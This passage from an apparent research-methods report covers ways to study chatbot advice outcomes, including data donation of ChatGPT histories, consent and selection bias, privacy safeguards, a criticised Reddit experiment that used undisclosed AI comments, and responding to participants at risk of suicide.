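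The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which forbid undisclosed AI comments, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The researchers had deceived the forum's members for a study that will probably never be peer reviewed. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members.

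### Data donation

In data donation, users obtain their own records from a company and give them to researchers. The company only has to provide the file, and participants know about the transfer. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people this way for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Half of the participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives them no such right, but OpenAI lets users everywhere export their histories.

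Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for the conversations and offered $1 for an optional file listing the responses the user had rated. They did not collect the file with the user's name and contact details, and promised to delete everything within three years of the project's end. Participants also completed a survey about their backgrounds and use of chatbots, but it included no questions about how any advice had turned out.

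The file of rated responses makes donation a promising way to answer this report's question. With a participant's permission, a researcher could find advice the participant had rated and ask what happened next. The donated histories contain about 826,000 exchanges. If people rated 0.6% of them, as Google's developers did with their coding assistant, there would be about 5,000 ratings. However, participants would have to remember events from months or years ago, and might remember an answer they liked as more useful than it was.

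Karnam and colleagues stress another advantage of donated histories. People wrote the messages before they knew a researcher would read them, so they had no reason to write differently. A study that recruits people first and collects the chats they write afterwards loses this advantage.

Researchers have several ways to protect people who donate their data. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a script on each participant's own computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. Such a script may well leave in other identifying details, such as that a participant's sister is the only vet in a small town.

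*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no record of which participant donated which chats. It stored email addresses separately from the chats and replaced each address with a one-way hash after the participant was paid. Participants were therefore told that their chat histories could not be deleted on request later. This protects donors well if the data leak, but it makes a follow-up survey impossible.

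A study that needs a follow-up could instead give a separate organisation the list that links names to codes. The researchers would see only the codes. The organisation would send the surveys, handle requests to withdraw, and destroy the list after the last survey.

### Who agrees to linkage

People who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and offered them $20 for their chat histories. 237 of them (21%) donated, and those with higher wellbeing were less likely to do so. The donated chats may therefore make the app's users look unhappier than they are. Donors also chose which conversations to share, and a person who followed bad advice may be too embarrassed to share the conversation containing it.

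A higher share of people agreed in Sehgal and colleagues' study, where 425 of 767 (55%) shared their Prolific records. All 767 had already donated their chats, so the researchers could compare those who shared their records with those who declined. The two groups used ChatGPT about as much each day. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether those who declined had used ChatGPT for paid studies, which they would have had most reason to hide. The comparison also leaves out anyone who refused to donate their chats.

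In a 2009 BMJ review of 17 studies, Kho and colleagues found that patients who let researchers use their medical records often differed from those who did not in age, sex, education, income or health. The differences had no consistent direction, so researchers cannot assume that volunteers are healthier and adjust for that.

How researchers ask for consent also affects who takes part. In a British trial by Junghans and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2005, doctors' surgeries invited patients with angina, a heart condition, to join a study. Researchers would contact a random half of the patients only if they opted in, and the other half unless they opted out. In the opt-in group, 38% took part, compared with 50% in the opt-out group. The opt-in participants were also healthier, with 9% limited in their daily activities compared with 20% of the opt-out participants. Opt-in gives people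 more control, but in this trial it left out many of the sicker patients.

The bias from refusals can still be small. Sakshaug and Kreuter (2012) examined a German survey that asked people for permission to link their answers to employment and benefit records. They could also check the records of people who refused, and found that refusals distorted most estimates less than other problems did, such as people not answering the survey at all. A chatbot company could make a similar check possible by reporting the average rating given by people who refused linkage, but some of those people might reasonably object to this too.

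### Participants in danger

Linked data may show that a participant is at risk of suicide or violence. Therapists in many American states have a legal duty to act when a patient seriously threatens another person. Researchers who are not treating anyone usually have no clear legal duty, but ethics boards generally expect them to have a plan for responding. Researchers may be unable to help because they often don't know who the person is. The GDPR is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since it allows the use of personal data to protect someone's life.

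In the donated Character.AI chats, Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18.0% of the conversations in which users disclosed the most about themselves. Some of these may have been role-play, which is common on the app. The researchers had promised anonymity and collected no identifying information, so they had no direct way to find out whether a participant needed help. Donated chats can also be years old, and a message from 2023 is weak evidence of the danger someone is in today.

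With live data, researchers could act in time but would face many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 participants are in serious danger, and a classifier detects 90 of them but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1,089 people, of whom only about 8% are in danger. Sending the police to all of them would frighten many people who are fine, and could discourage others from confiding in anyone. A trained person could read the flagged conversations first, but participants would have to agree to this in advance, and researchers would have to drop OpenAI's rule that no human reads the chats.

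Some researchers avoid the problem by not asking about suicidal thoughts. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, ends with a question about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and researchers who can't respond quickly to the answers often use an eight-question version without it. Two-question scales like the one in the UK advice trial leave it out too. This is understandable, but without the question, researchers can't tell whether a chatbot made suicidal thoughts more common.

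Helping participants also changes the results. If a researcher phones a woman who has written about killing herself and she recovers, nobody can know what would have happened if she had kept talking only to the chatbot. The researcher should count the call as a bad outcome, so that her recovery doesn't make the chatbot look safe. The filter that removed harmful replies in the UK trial affected the results in a similar way.

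Researchers are right to accept these losses, since it would be unethical to let people come to harm just to measure it. But the same caution keeps many of the people most at risk out of the research. Phang and colleagues did not directly study vulnerable users, and Chatterji and colleagues excluded anyone who gave an age under 18. Researchers could ask such people who already use chatbots heavily to share their ratings and answer surveys, with a clinician on call. They would learn more about them without exposing them to anything new, but this would still depend on the people in most trouble agreeing to take part.
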